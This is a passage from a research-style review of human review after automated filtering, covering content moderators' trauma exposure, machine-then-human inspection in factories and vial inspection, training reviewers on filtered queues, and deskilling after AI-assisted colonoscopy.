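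Staff numbers have fallen too. The Spanish union CCOO said the end of Meta's contract with Telus, a moderation company in Barcelona, affected 2,059 workers. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) cites a Guardian report in which employees described "skeleton teams" after layoffs cut some groups by half or two thirds. Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that TikTok is making a similar change.

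Each remaining moderator's exposure rises if staff numbers fall by a larger proportion than the number of disturbing items left for human review. If software took over half of the disturbing items and a team lost two thirds of its members, each remaining moderator would see 1.5 times as many as before. Meta's public reports concentrate on mistaken enforcement against users rather than moderators' exposure, and its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced worldwide figures on enforcement precision to track such mistakes. A platform could use its own logs to count the disturbing items each moderator reviews.

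### Surveys of moderators

Research on moderators' mental health is recent and limited. Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators*, reviewed ways to evaluate support for moderators and recommended practices to employers. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found only a few studies that had tried to measure moderators' well-being, and little agreement about what to measure.

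Ruth Spence, a psychologist at Middlesex University, and her colleagues have done much of this work. For *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* (2023), they interviewed 11 commercial moderators whose work exposed them to child sexual abuse material. The moderators described intrusive thoughts, disturbed sleep, cynicism and detachment. Interviews like these can show what kinds of harm to look for, but not how common those harms are.

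The group then surveyed 167 moderators anonymously online for *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (2024). On a ten-question scale of psychological distress, 34.6% scored in the moderate-to-severe range. Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored higher than those who saw it less than once a month. They also had more symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering.

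The link between exposure and symptoms stopped being statistically significant when the researchers added three workplace factors to their model: supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work, and guilt about taking breaks. The researchers concluded that good working conditions can protect moderators. That may be right, but the survey measured everything at one time. A distressed person may withdraw from colleagues or feel guilty about breaks, in which case adding these factors removed part of the harm the researchers were trying to measure.

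The researchers recruited through social media and professional networks and asked respondents to pass the survey on, so moderators who were already struggling may have been more likely to answer. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, reduced this problem by surveying a single company, where 160 of about 200 moderators responded. Of the respondents, 24.4% had moderate-to-severe distress. The rate across the company would have been about 20% if none of the non-respondents had that level of distress, and about 40% if all of them did.

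The lower rate in the company survey fits the idea that self-selection inflated the first result, but the company's moderators were also younger, more often male and mostly in Asia. Neither survey included people who had quit. If the worst affected leave early, surveys of current staff underestimate the harm.

The company survey again found more symptoms among people with daily exposure. The table gives average scores, adjusted for sex, age, location and time in the job.

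| How often moderators saw distressing content | Distress (0–40) | Secondary trauma (17–85) | Well-being (7–35) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily | 16.9 | 51.5 | 21.5 |
| Weekly or monthly | 12.7 | 42.8 | 22.5 |
| Less often | 12.3 | 42.6 | 23.2 |

Moderators who saw distressing content daily had much higher distress and secondary trauma than those who saw it weekly or less often, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. The weekly and rarer groups barely differed, so the harm may begin only when people no longer have time to recover. The causation could also run partly the other way, because moderators judged for themselves how often they saw distressing content, and someone who is already anxious or depressed may find more of it distressing.

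### A comparison group

Repetitive, low-status work can be depressing whatever it involves, so a high rate of symptoms among moderators doesn't show that disturbing content caused them. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, addressed this problem by comparing 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who labelled data or provided technical support. The two groups were similar in age, education and income.

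On questionnaires, 26% of the moderators scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), against 15% of the comparison group. For depression, the rates were 42% and 31%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Much of the gap between the moderators' depression rate and the general population's also appeared in the comparison group. Gauthier and colleagues note that support staff are not an ideal comparison, because dealing with frustrated customers can itself cause distress.

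In clinical interviews, trained interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one of the 19 moderators, although the questionnaire had flagged five. They also rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as more severe than the comparison group's, with averages of 5.6 and 0.04 on a scale that runs to 80. The difference was small in absolute terms but very large in standard deviations (1.5).

Gauthier and colleagues' most striking result is that moderators were eight times as likely as the comparison group to have a current mood disorder, but this is based on three cases among the moderators and none in the comparison group. An exact test, which suits such small numbers better than the test they used, gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the difference could easily be due to chance. More than half of the moderators had had major depression at some point in their lives, about twice the rate in the comparison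 group, but some of those episodes may have come before the job.

The same paper reports on 166 moderators who worked for international contractors, mainly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. On questionnaires, 26% had probable PTSD and 48.5% had probable depression. The study did not interview these moderators or include a comparison group for them. If the PTSD questionnaire overcounted as much for them as it did in Seattle, the true rate would be closer to 5%, but this estimate is very rough because the Seattle ratio is based on one diagnosis.

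Court cases add evidence that individual moderators have become ill. The Psychologist's *Invisible workers, hidden dangers* reports that moderators who developed PTSD sued Microsoft and Facebook. According to the 2025 systematic review, technology firms have paid tens of millions of dollars in settlements to moderators diagnosed with PTSD. Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish court ruling that attributed a moderator's mental illness to the work. That ruling is stronger evidence about cause than a settlement, because a company may settle to avoid a trial. These cases can't be used to estimate how common such illness is, because moderators who stay well don't sue.

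### Days, hours and items

None of these studies measured the kind of exposure that a filter changes. In the earlier worked example, a moderator sees 10 disturbing items a day without the filter and 200 with it, but would answer "daily" in Spence's surveys either way.

Gauthier and colleagues asked how many hours a day people spent sorting potentially distressing content. Among the international moderators, each extra hour was associated with a 0.64-point higher score on the PTSD questionnaire, where 27.5 indicates probable PTSD. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.64 to 1.91, so the data are compatible with no effect or with a substantial one. At the upper end of that interval, someone who spent four more hours a day on this work would score about 8 points higher.

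The true effect of hours could well be larger than the estimate, because the statistical model also adjusted for intrusive memories of the work and the distress they caused, which are among the ways exposure would cause harm. Most participants spent about four hours a day or less on such content, possibly because employers set limits, so the study could not measure the effect of longer exposure.

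Hours spent reviewing also don't measure how many disturbing items a moderator sees. Moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds for a decision. At 20 seconds each, they review 720 items in four hours, of which about 14 would be disturbing at a 2% share and 288 at 40%. A survey that recorded only hours would not distinguish between these exposures. Platforms could settle the question by linking their logs of what each moderator saw to confidential health surveys, taken before people start the job and repeated afterwards.

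### Blurring and other ways to soften the material

The most promising experiments changed how images look. *HateBuffer* (2025) summarises one by Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), who showed moderators images in greyscale or with blurring. The moderators had more positive emotional responses and performed as well as before. In another experiment, people could uncover parts of a blurred image when they needed to, which reduced their distress further without making them slower or less accurate. The second experiment used online crowd workers, so it can't show whether the benefit lasts through months of daily work.

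Blurring also hides information. *Leveraging Large-scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models* (2022) notes that the greyscale and blurring experiment found usability problems with blurred images, and argues that people often can't tell what a blurred image shows. This matters more after a filter has removed the clear violations. Suppose moderators can judge 90% of blatant images through the blur but only 30% of ambiguous ones. They would have to uncover 40% of the images in a queue with equal numbers of each, but 70% if software had removed the blatant ones. Greyscale may work better for an ambiguous queue because it keeps shapes visible, though it would hide details that depend on colour, such as blood.

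Measures that do not alter the images have done less well. *No evidence of protection* (2026) tested the common online advice to imagine bulletproof glass between oneself and the screen. The technique did not reduce intrusive thoughts or anxiety among 202 crowd workers doing a simulated moderation task. *Awe versus aww* had more than 300 experienced moderators judge 200 invented posts and tested whether seeing pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during breaks would help them. The researchers concluded that accumulated negative emotion probably cancelled most of the benefit.

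The evidence on counselling and other workplace services is mixed. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, people who used them had less secondary trauma but no less general distress, while the 2024 survey found no link with either. Both results are hard to interpret because people who feel worse have more reason to seek help. About 61% of the company's moderators said the service made them feel heard or valued. Those who worried about confidentiality were considerably more distressed, so employers that want people to use such a service should keep its records from managers.

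### Caps, rotation and harmless items

Exposure caps and rotation reduce how much disturbing material each moderator sees by spreading it over more people. In the example with 20,000 disturbing items, a cap of 50 a day would require 400 moderators instead of 100. Each would reach the cap after 125 items, a quarter of the daily quota, and would need other work for the rest of the day. The filter has already removed most of the harmless posts that could have filled that time.

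A cap on hours is simpler to enforce but stops limiting exposure when the filter changes the mix of items. In this example, an employer that had limited graphic work to four hours a day before installing the filter would need to cut the limit to about 12 minutes to keep exposure at 14 items. Few employers would cut it that far, but the calculation shows why a cap should count items, preferably weighted by severity.

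Rotation also depends on having enough staff. If four teams take turns on the graphic queue, each person's average exposure falls by three quarters, but the platform has to employ all four. Rotation might also give people time to recover between spells, which could matter if the step between weekly and daily exposure in Spence and DeMarco's data is real. Spence and DeMarco recommend rotation and compulsory breaks and say that both have been shown to reduce distress, but they cite a 2019 article by the journalist Casey Newton. Gauthier and colleagues recommend varying how much graphic material people see and when, but did not test this. No controlled trial of rotation or caps seems to have measured both symptoms and accuracy.

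Mixing in harmless items reduces moderators' exposure only if they replace disturbing ones. If a moderator reviews 500 items a day and 40% are disturbing, switching to 125 items from the queue and 375 harmless ones would lower the disturbing share to 10% and the moderator's daily exposure from 200 disturbing items to 50. It would also quadruple the staff needed to get through the queue. If the employer raised the quota instead, each moderator would see the same 200 disturbing items in a longer day. Harmless items would also make violations rarer in the queue, which could cause moderators to miss more of them. Adding extra violations to reduce misses would expose moderators to more disturbing material.

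### Whether exposure changes the standard

Daily exposure to graphic material may change how moderators judge it. Moderators interviewed by Spence's group reported becoming desensitised, and a person who is no longer shocked by a violent image may be less likely to call it a violation. The effect could be large if moderators rely on their own reactions. For a moderator with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion, a shift of half a standard deviation towards tolerance would raise misses from 16% to 31% of violations and cut false alarms from 16% to 7% of acceptable items. A written policy that lists what to remove should limit the shift, because moderators can check for a weapon or a wound whatever their emotional reaction.

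The evidence for emotional numbing is mixed. In the 2024 survey, time in the job was not significantly linked to distress or secondary trauma, which might be because moderators became desensitised or because those who could not cope left. *Awe versus aww* found that people who had moderated for longer had stronger negative experiences. Moderators who became more sensitive might remove more borderline posts. Concept change could also lead moderators to remove more of these posts if software removed most of the clear violations, while contrast could lead them to remove fewer in a queue full of graphic items.

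No published study seems to have measured whether exposure changes a moderator's standard. A platform could test this by adding the same graded set of posts, from harmless to severe, to moderators' queues when they start and again months later. It could then compare moderators on graphic queues with colleagues on milder ones.

A drift in moderators' standards could also spread to the software. According to The Decoder, Meta's language models learn from the past decisions of human reviewers. If those reviewers had become more tolerant of violent posts, the models would learn the same tolerance and clear posts that moderators would once have removed.

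## Machine-then-human inspection in factories

In many factories, cameras inspect every part, and people re-inspect only the parts the cameras reject. A positive case here is a defective part.

Circuit boards are a typical example. On the lines that *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025) describes, an optical machine measures each soldering spot against limits set by a test engineer. Boards that pass go to the next step, and the rest go to a manual station, where operators find that many are "false calls", boards with nothing wrong. *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (2023) describes a line with a further check. The machine flags individual pins, an operator labels each flagged pin good or bad, and another examines those labeled bad under a microscope. Some of these turn out to be "false scrap", pins with no defect.

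The machine makes many false calls partly because it checks so many spots on every board. If it wrongly flags 1 soldering spot in 10,000 and a board has 1,000 spots, nearly 10% of perfect boards will go to the manual station.

### Inspection in series

Let m₁ be the share of defective parts that the machine misses and f₁ the share of good parts that it rejects. Let m₂ and f₂ be the same rates for the person. A defect escapes if the machine misses it, or if the machine catches it and the person then passes it:

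escaped defects = m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂

The factory scraps a good part only if both reject it:

scrapped good parts = f₁f₂

A person who sees only the parts the machine rejects can never reduce the number of defects that escape. They can only recover good parts that the machine wrongly rejected, and they will let some defects through in the process.

Suppose 100,000 parts arrive and 100 are defective. The machine catches 99% of the defects and rejects 1% of the good parts, so the human review queue holds 99 defective and 999 good parts. About 9% of the queue is defective, compared with 0.1% of the parts on the line. A person who catches 90% of the defects and wrongly rejects 10% of the good parts recovers about 900 good parts but passes about 10 defective ones. This raises the number of defective parts that get through inspection from 1 with the machine alone to about 11.

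Having the operator recheck the machine's rejects saves about 91 good parts for each extra defective part that gets through. If a missed defect costs more than 91 good parts, as it might for a cheap component in a car's brakes, the factory should scrap everything the machine rejects. Including the operator's wages lowers the break-even point below 91 parts.

The table compares this arrangement with others, using the same error rates and assuming that the machine and the person make their errors independently.

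| Arrangement | Parts that people inspect | Defects that escape | Good parts scrapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine alone | 0 | 1 | 999 |
| Machine first, people re-inspect its rejects | 1,098 | 11 | 100 |
| People first, machine re-inspects their rejects | 100,000 | 11 | 100 |
| Both inspect every part, and either can reject it | 100,000 | 0.1 | 10,889 |

Putting the human inspection first wouldn't change the results in theory, because the factory would still scrap only the parts that fail both inspections. But people would have to inspect 91 times as many parts, and with only 1 part in 1,000 defective, they would probably miss more than 10% of the defects because of the low-prevalence effect. If they missed 30%, 31 defects would escape.

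In parallel inspection, where either inspector can reject a part, the formulas swap. Escapes fall to m₁m₂, but the share of good parts scrapped rises to f₁ + (1 − f₁)f₂, which is more than a tenth of production here. Having people re-inspect only the parts the machine accepts would give the same totals, but they would be looking for a single defect among 98,902 parts. Hardly anyone could sustain a 90% detection rate on such a task. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues, 2017) describes human detection as ineffective on lines with one defect per million parts.

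*Pairing human and machine-vision in industrial inspection tasks* (1993) refers to a "fault rate effect", in which inspectors detect fewer defects at each successive stage of re-inspection. This makes sense if each stage removes defects and passes on the rest. When only rejects move on, the share of defects rises instead. It goes from 0.1% on the line to 9% at the operator's station, and to 47% if a second operator re-inspects what the first one rejected. Extra stages soon stop being worthwhile, though. With the same error rates, the second operator would rescue 90 more good parts and pass 9 more defects, or 10 rescued parts per missed defect, compared with 91 for the first operator. Using a microscope should lower those error rates.

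### When the machine and the person make the same mistakes

The formulas need a correction if whatever fools the camera also tends to fool the person. The general versions are:

escaped defects = m₁ + m₂ − (share of defects that both miss)

scrapped good parts = share of good parts that both reject

If errors are independent, the machine and the person both miss a share m₁m₂ of defective parts and both wrongly reject a share f₁f₂ of good parts. Positive correlation raises both shares, which reduces escapes and increases scrap. In the worked example, a correlation of 0.1 between the machine's and the person's errors lowers escapes only from 10.9 to 10.6 but raises the number of scrapped good parts from 100 to about 400. The person wrongly rejects 10% of all good parts but 40% of the good parts in this queue. A factory that tested its operators on ordinary good parts would therefore greatly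 overestimate how many good parts re-inspection would save from scrap.

### How well people inspect

The assumed 90% detection rate may be optimistic. Judi See, Drury and colleagues put typical inspection errors at 20–30%, and consider an error rate of 1 in 1,000 possible only for very simple tasks. *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (See, 2015) reports an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in which 82 inspectors examined 140 parts of the kind used in nuclear weapons. They rejected 85% of the defective parts and 35% of the good ones. At those rates, the operators in the worked example would let 16 defects through and rescue about 650 good parts.

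Inspectors working without a machine have to find defects themselves, whereas a machine can point an operator to the suspicious spot. Drury, an industrial engineer, divides inspection into searching and deciding. *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks* (Embrey, 1976) describes his comparison of studies on coins, bottles, food and sheet glass. When inspectors had more time per item, they rejected more of the faulty items but also more of the good ones. Drury's explanation is that hurried inspectors don't reach the places where they might find a defect, or something that looks like one.

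Searching is also harder on complex products. Embrey cites a 1966 study by Harris, in which judges rated the complexity of ten items of equipment and inspectors found a smaller share of the defects in the more complex ones. In a 1975 study by McFarling and Heimstra, people spent longer inspecting circuit boards with more circuitry but still detected fewer defects. Software that marks the suspicious spot should therefore help most on complex products. That leaves the operator to decide whether the spot is a defect, and the good parts in the queue are ones that looked defective enough for the camera system to flag.

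### Defect rates and feedback

The series formulas treat m₂ and f₂ as fixed. *Integrating Human Factors Models into Statistical Quality Control* disputes this because many studies show that both kinds of error change with the quality of the incoming items.

Inspectors do not always adjust their standards in the right direction, however. In a 1969 experiment described by Embrey, Wallack and Adams had seven inspectors check electrical cables for damage in lots that were 5%, 15%, 25% or 35% defective. The inspectors' criteria did not follow the defect rate, and they were furthest from the best value at 5%. Embrey points out that the inspectors had trained only on lots that were 15% to 80% defective. The rewards and penalties in the experiment were also imaginary.

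*An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density* (Drury and Addison, 1973) uses ten months of records from a glassworks. Inspectors checked every item (colour television tubes, according to Embrey), and special examiners rechecked samples of what they had accepted and rejected. After twelve weeks, the factory moved the examiners close to the inspection point, so inspectors learned the results much sooner. The share of faults that inspectors missed fell by half. Their criterion followed the incoming defect rate only after this change, which agrees with the laboratory finding that people need feedback to learn a base rate. Their sensitivity (d′) also rose. Embrey could not fully explain this, but suggested that the examiners may have taught the inspectors what the important defects looked like. The study had no comparison group, and the examiners could make mistakes too.

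Drury and Addison also showed how to estimate inspectors' error rates from such samples. Let P be the share of items that inspectors accept, y the share of accepted items that are faulty, and x the share of rejected items that are good. Then

incoming defect rate = yP + (1 − x)(1 − P)

miss rate = yP / (incoming defect rate)

In the worked example, the operator accepts 82.8% of the queue. About 1.1% of the parts she accepts are faulty, and 53% of the parts she rejects are good. The formulas correctly return an incoming defect rate of 9% and a miss rate of 10%. A manager who checked only the scrap bin would find that more than half the parts were good and might tell her to pass more, even though she wrongly rejects only one good part in ten.

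In Embrey's laboratory experiments, people could adjust their criterion to a new defect rate between sessions if they received feedback, and within a session if someone warned them first. A factory that changes its machine's settings mid-shift should probably tell its operators how the mix of parts will change.

### Queues full of false rejects

Under the series formula, a machine that rejects parts on weak evidence seems to work better, because people can correct its false rejects but never see its misses. *Evaluation of best system performance* compared ways of dividing the work and found that people and computers did best when they shared both the search and the decision. Accuracy was highest when the system had a "risky" bias, which in signal detection usually means being quick to report a defect.

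Setting the machine to reject parts more readily also sends more good parts to the queue. If the machine in the worked example rejected 5% of good parts instead of 1%, it would catch 99.9% of defects instead of 99%, under the standard model with two equally wide curves. The queue would grow from 1,098 parts to about 5,100, and the share of defective parts would fall from 9% to 2%. The number of defects that escaped would then depend on how the operator reacted.

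| Operator's reaction to the longer queue | Share of defects the operator misses | Defects that escape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 10 |
| Misses rise as they did for the 2005 volunteers who searched for tools | 19% | 19 |
| Keeps the share of defects among passed parts constant | 50% | 50 |

The last row follows from another of Drury and Addison's findings, that the glass inspectors seemed to be trying to keep the outgoing share of defective items constant. Someone who does this relaxes when a smaller share of the incoming items is defective, which also happens when a machine adds good parts to the queue. The figure of 50 is an extreme case because it assumes the operator holds the outgoing share exactly constant. But even the middle row has nearly twice as many escapes as the original setting, so a machine that catches more defects can still lead to more escapes.

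Feedback can make the problem worse. On the circuit-board line with the microscope check, the second operator sees only the pins that the first operator called bad, so the first operator can learn about her false alarms from "false scrap" labels but never about her misses. She therefore has reason to pass more and more pins, like airport screeners who resolve baggage alarms.

*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a robotic cell that scans cooker hoods on an assembly line at the Silverline factory. Its defect detector was about 85% accurate, and most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods. Operators could easily learn to ignore warnings about white hoods, including the occasional correct one. With the cell in use, the time to check a hood fell from 82 to 61 seconds, and operators looked at it 82% fewer times. These figures show that the work became lighter,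 but not whether operators caught as many defects. Some operators said they felt less engaged and were wary of leaving quality decisions to the AI.

Inspectors may also become too ready to confirm defects. *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface*, a 2023 paper about sensors for a particle detector, describes software that flags images with possible scratches, dust or stains for a human inspector. The team also sends the inspector 10% of the images that the software considers normal, because inspectors who saw only flagged images would have a "natural tendency to approve all images as anomalous". The software considered 85% of 5,030 images normal, so the inspector would see about 750 flagged images and 430 others. The extra images also give the inspector a chance to find about a tenth of the anomalies that the software missed.

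The two tendencies are compatible if people adapt to how often the machine is right. If the sensor study's error rates apply to whole images, about 60% of the flagged images contained a real anomaly, compared with 9% of the rejected parts in the worked example. An inspector would have reason to trust most flags on the sensors and dismiss most flags on the parts.

One remedy is a second filter between the machine and the operators. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* defines two measures for it. Volume reduction is the decrease in good boards at the manual station, and a slip is a defective board that the filter releases. If a filter in the worked example released 80% of the good parts and 1% of the defective ones, the queue would shrink from 1,098 parts to about 300, a third of them defective. The filter would release about one defective part, but the operator could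 offset this by missing 9% of the remaining defects instead of 10%.

Such filters can also release too many defective parts, as *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) warns. It cites a semiconductor inspection system whose last stage had a precision of 98.2% when it accepted units as good, so 1.8% of the units it accepted were defective. In the worked example, 1.1% of the parts that the operator passes are defective. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because they also depend on how many defects reach each stage.

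Another option is to tell operators why the machine rejected each item. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) tested factory workers on products with wrong or faulty components and assembly errors. An explanation might help an operator distinguish a real defect from a familiar false alarm.

### Injectable medicines

Manufacturers of injectable drugs also inspect every vial, but the rules leave them less freedom to weigh missed defects against scrap. The Parenteral Drug Association (PDA, 2024) states that manufacturers must inspect each final container with a qualified method and reject every unit in which they find visible particles. In the United States, the mandatory standard is Chapter 790 of the US Pharmacopeia (USP). Chapter 1790 is optional guidance on meeting it, according to *USP monograph &lt;1790&gt; "Visual Inspection of Injections" comes into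 force*.

A vial rejected by a machine doesn't necessarily contain a particle. USP's *Visual Inspection of Injections* excludes gas bubbles from its definition of particulate matter, so a camera that rejects a vial because of a bubble has made a false reject. A person who re-inspects the vial and finds only a bubble would have grounds to pass it, but passing a vial with a visible particle because the particle looks harmless would break the rule. ISPE, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, says each company must design its own inspection programme around these principles and qualify the process. Since re-inspection can return a rejected vial to the batch, it makes sense to qualify that step on machine-rejected vials rather than on a general test set.

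People are well suited to this second inspection. PharmTech reports that human and automated inspection can be about equally sensitive, but that people reject fewer good vials because they cope better with normal variation between containers, particularly moulded ones. In terms of the series formulas, the machine and the person falsely reject different vials, which is when re-inspection recovers the most good ones.

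The difficult vials are those with barely visible particles. USP calls visual inspection "a probabilistic process", in which the chance of detection depends on features such as a particle's size, shape and colour. Suppose an inspector has a 60% chance of noticing a certain particle on each inspection. A single re-inspection would pass the vial 40% of the time, and requiring two people to pass it independently would cut this to 16%.

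In the worked example, the two-person rule would reduce escapes from 11 to 2, while rescued good parts would fall only from about 900 to 810. It would nearly double human inspections, from 1,098 to about 2,000. Escapes would fall less if both people overlooked the same defects, as pairs of volunteers often did when they searched simulated luggage together.

Manufacturers also test a sample of the vials that pass inspection. In the process that Shabushnig (2022) outlines from Chapter 1790, this acceptance sampling happens after every unit has been inspected and before packaging, and the company analyses its rejects for trends. A sample from the whole batch would be unlikely to reveal careless re-inspection. If the parts in the worked example were vials, 11 of the 99,811 accepted would be defective, and a random sample of 300 would have only a 3% chance of including one. A sample of 300 from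 the 909 vials that the machine rejected and operators then accepted would have a 98% chance of including one, so a manufacturer that re-inspects rejects should sample those vials separately.

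## Training new reviewers when routine cases are automated

Nearly all the radiologists who read filtered queues today must have trained on the full stream, where most exams are normal and easy. A trainee who starts after filtering begins will see few of those exams. With the Norwegian filter that clears exams scored 1–7, she would see cancer more than three times as often per exam, which is an advantage. But she would not see 71% of the exams, and so would lose most of her practice in recognising healthy tissue.

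### What routine cases teach

*Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example* describes expert radiologists as noticing departures from a mental picture of a normal image. They do not seem to scan the image systematically. A trainee who sees only the exams that software found suspicious would build her picture of normal from the healthy women whose images are least typical.

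Beginners may mostly learn to recognise normal images. *Image interpretation performance* tested radiography students at entry and again at graduation. Mean accuracy rose by 16%, specificity by 27% and sensitivity by only 5%. The study had only about 23 graduates, but the pattern is plausible because a novice can often see that something looks odd without knowing that it is harmless.

Formal teaching includes few normal images. *Improvement of radiographer commenting accuracy of the appendicular skeleton* describes a course in which 75% of the practice cases were abnormal. In *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists*, a radiologist says that academic training doesn't normally cover reading normal cases. Routine work has made up for this gap, but an automated filter removes much of that work.

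Trainees also learn from routine work how rare positives are. If 0.6% of women have cancer, more than half of all batches of 100 exams contain no cancer. At the 2.3% prevalence of the Norwegian queue, only about one batch in ten contains none. A trainee who read only that queue would learn a base rate that suits it but not the full stream, which she might have to read if the software failed or if she moved to a clinic without it.

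Trainees' speed and confidence probably suffer too. Easy exams let them practise making quick, correct decisions. On a queue of mostly hard cases they would be wrong much more often, and might lose confidence or refer too many cases to a senior colleague. These effects are guesses, because studies of trainees don't seem to have measured them.

### Easy cases before hard ones

Practising an easy version of a task can be the best preparation for a hard one. In 1952, Lawrence found that rats were better at telling two similar shades apart if they had started with very different shades than if they had practised on the similar ones throughout. Ahissar and Hochstein found a comparable effect in people in 1997. Volunteers who practised an easy visual search also improved on new versions of the display, while those who practised a hard one improved mainly on the version they had seen.

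This is probably because a hard example doesn't show a learner which features matter. A trainee who learns that a faint shadow was cancer still doesn't know whether its edge, density or position indicated it. A large tumour with obvious spikes makes the relevant feature clear, and she can then look for weaker signs of it.

In 2014, Hornsby and Love trained novices to sort mammograms into normal and cancerous. One group practised only on fairly unambiguous images, and the other on a representative range. The first group was more accurate when both later sorted a range of images that included hard ones. But it had trouble with images very unlike those it had seen, so clear examples are a good start but not enough on their own. Two-sided routing automates the clear cases, so beginners see mostly ambiguous ones.

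Hard queues may have one advantage for learners who already know the basics. In an experiment that Hatala, Brooks and Norman published in 2003, students learned to read electrocardiograms. Those who practised on different diagnoses in mixed order later diagnosed about 46% of new recordings correctly, against about 30% for those who practised one diagnosis at a time. Mixed practice forces people to work out what separates similar conditions. A filtered queue constantly requires the same comparison, because it mixes cancers with healthy tissue that resembles cancer.

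### How the practice mix carries over

The share of normal cases in training affects a beginner's criterion as well as her skill. In *Chest X-ray evaluation training*, Van Geel, Kok and colleagues (2019) had 103 medical students practise on 20 chest X-rays, with feedback after each. The X-rays were 30% normal for some students and 70% normal for the others. After a five-minute break, all the students judged 20 new X-rays, of which 60% were normal. The table pools the groups that trained on the same mix, and its last two columns are calculated from the other columns.

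| Share of normal X-rays in practice | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 97.0% | 56.0% | 2.0 | −0.9 |
| 70% | 89.4% | 69.5% | 1.8 | −0.4 |

The students differed mainly in their criterion for calling an X-ray abnormal. Those who had practised mostly on abnormal X-rays were more likely to call a new one abnormal, but no more likely to name the right diagnosis. Van Geel and colleagues cite an earlier study by Pusic's group that found the same trade-off in emergency residents. If 50 of 1,000 X-rays were abnormal, the students in the first row would find about 4 more of them than those in the second, but would also raise about 130 more false alarms.

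Both groups called too many of the test X-rays abnormal (65% and 54%, when only 40% were). The teaching video may have contributed, because it showed 16 abnormal X-rays and only 2 normal ones. Students who watched the video before practising had a specificity 6 to 8 points higher than those who practised first, with about the same sensitivity.

Telling people that prevalence has changed may not undo what practice has taught them. In *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (Tai, Grange and Honey, 2026), 48 students played firefighters removing explosive cylinders from a virtual building. In training, the building held an average of either two or six explosive cylinders among 25. Before the test, the researchers told the students truthfully whether there would be more, fewer or about as many. Students who had trained with six and were tested with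 two removed more harmless cylinders than those who had trained with two. Students who had trained with two and were tested with six did no worse than those who had trained with six, but hardly anyone in any group missed an explosive cylinder, so there was little room for a difference to appear.

This suggests that a trainee who learned on a queue rich in positives would flag too many cases on the full stream, even if warned. However, each group had only 12 students, they got no feedback during the test, and a missed cylinder was much worse than a needless removal. Tai and colleagues recommend varying the number of targets during training so people don't settle on one expectation.

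Training also doesn't stop people from adapting to the mix of cases they see. Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022), in *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, asked 224 people, about half of them forensic science students, to compare 100 pairs of fingerprints. People wrongly declared a match on 45% of the non-matching pairs when half of all pairs matched, and on 70% when 90% matched. The students had studied forensic science for 20 months on average, but the mix affected them as much as it affected novices. Only half of the students had any training in fingerprints, so the result is weak evidence about qualified examiners. Everyone got feedback after each pair, so a poor standard learned in training might also fade once a reviewer gets regular feedback at work.

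### Losing a skill and never gaining it

Most worries about automation and skill are about people who are already competent. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (2026) defines deskilling as a decline in clinicians' existing abilities because they practise less on their own.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen as the doctor inspects the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found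 at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male, but adjusting for age and sex did not shrink the drop. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy stayed the same. Other changes are harder to rule out. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the endoscopists may have been more hurried or tired. The real rise was probably larger, because the study left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived. Osmani also doubts that endoscopists with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three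 months, and suggests their habits may have changed instead.

A Norwegian trial fits the idea of a change in habits. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists before they used the software, while they used it and after the researchers removed it, and measured the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The table compares unaided detection in the two studies.

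| Endoscopists | Before the software | Afterwards | When the second measurement took place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 experienced, Poland | 28.4% | 22.4% | On days without the software, while still using it on others |
| 6 experienced, Norway | 28.3% | 27.2% | After its removal |
| 7 inexperienced, Norway | 31.9% | 36.3% | After its removal |

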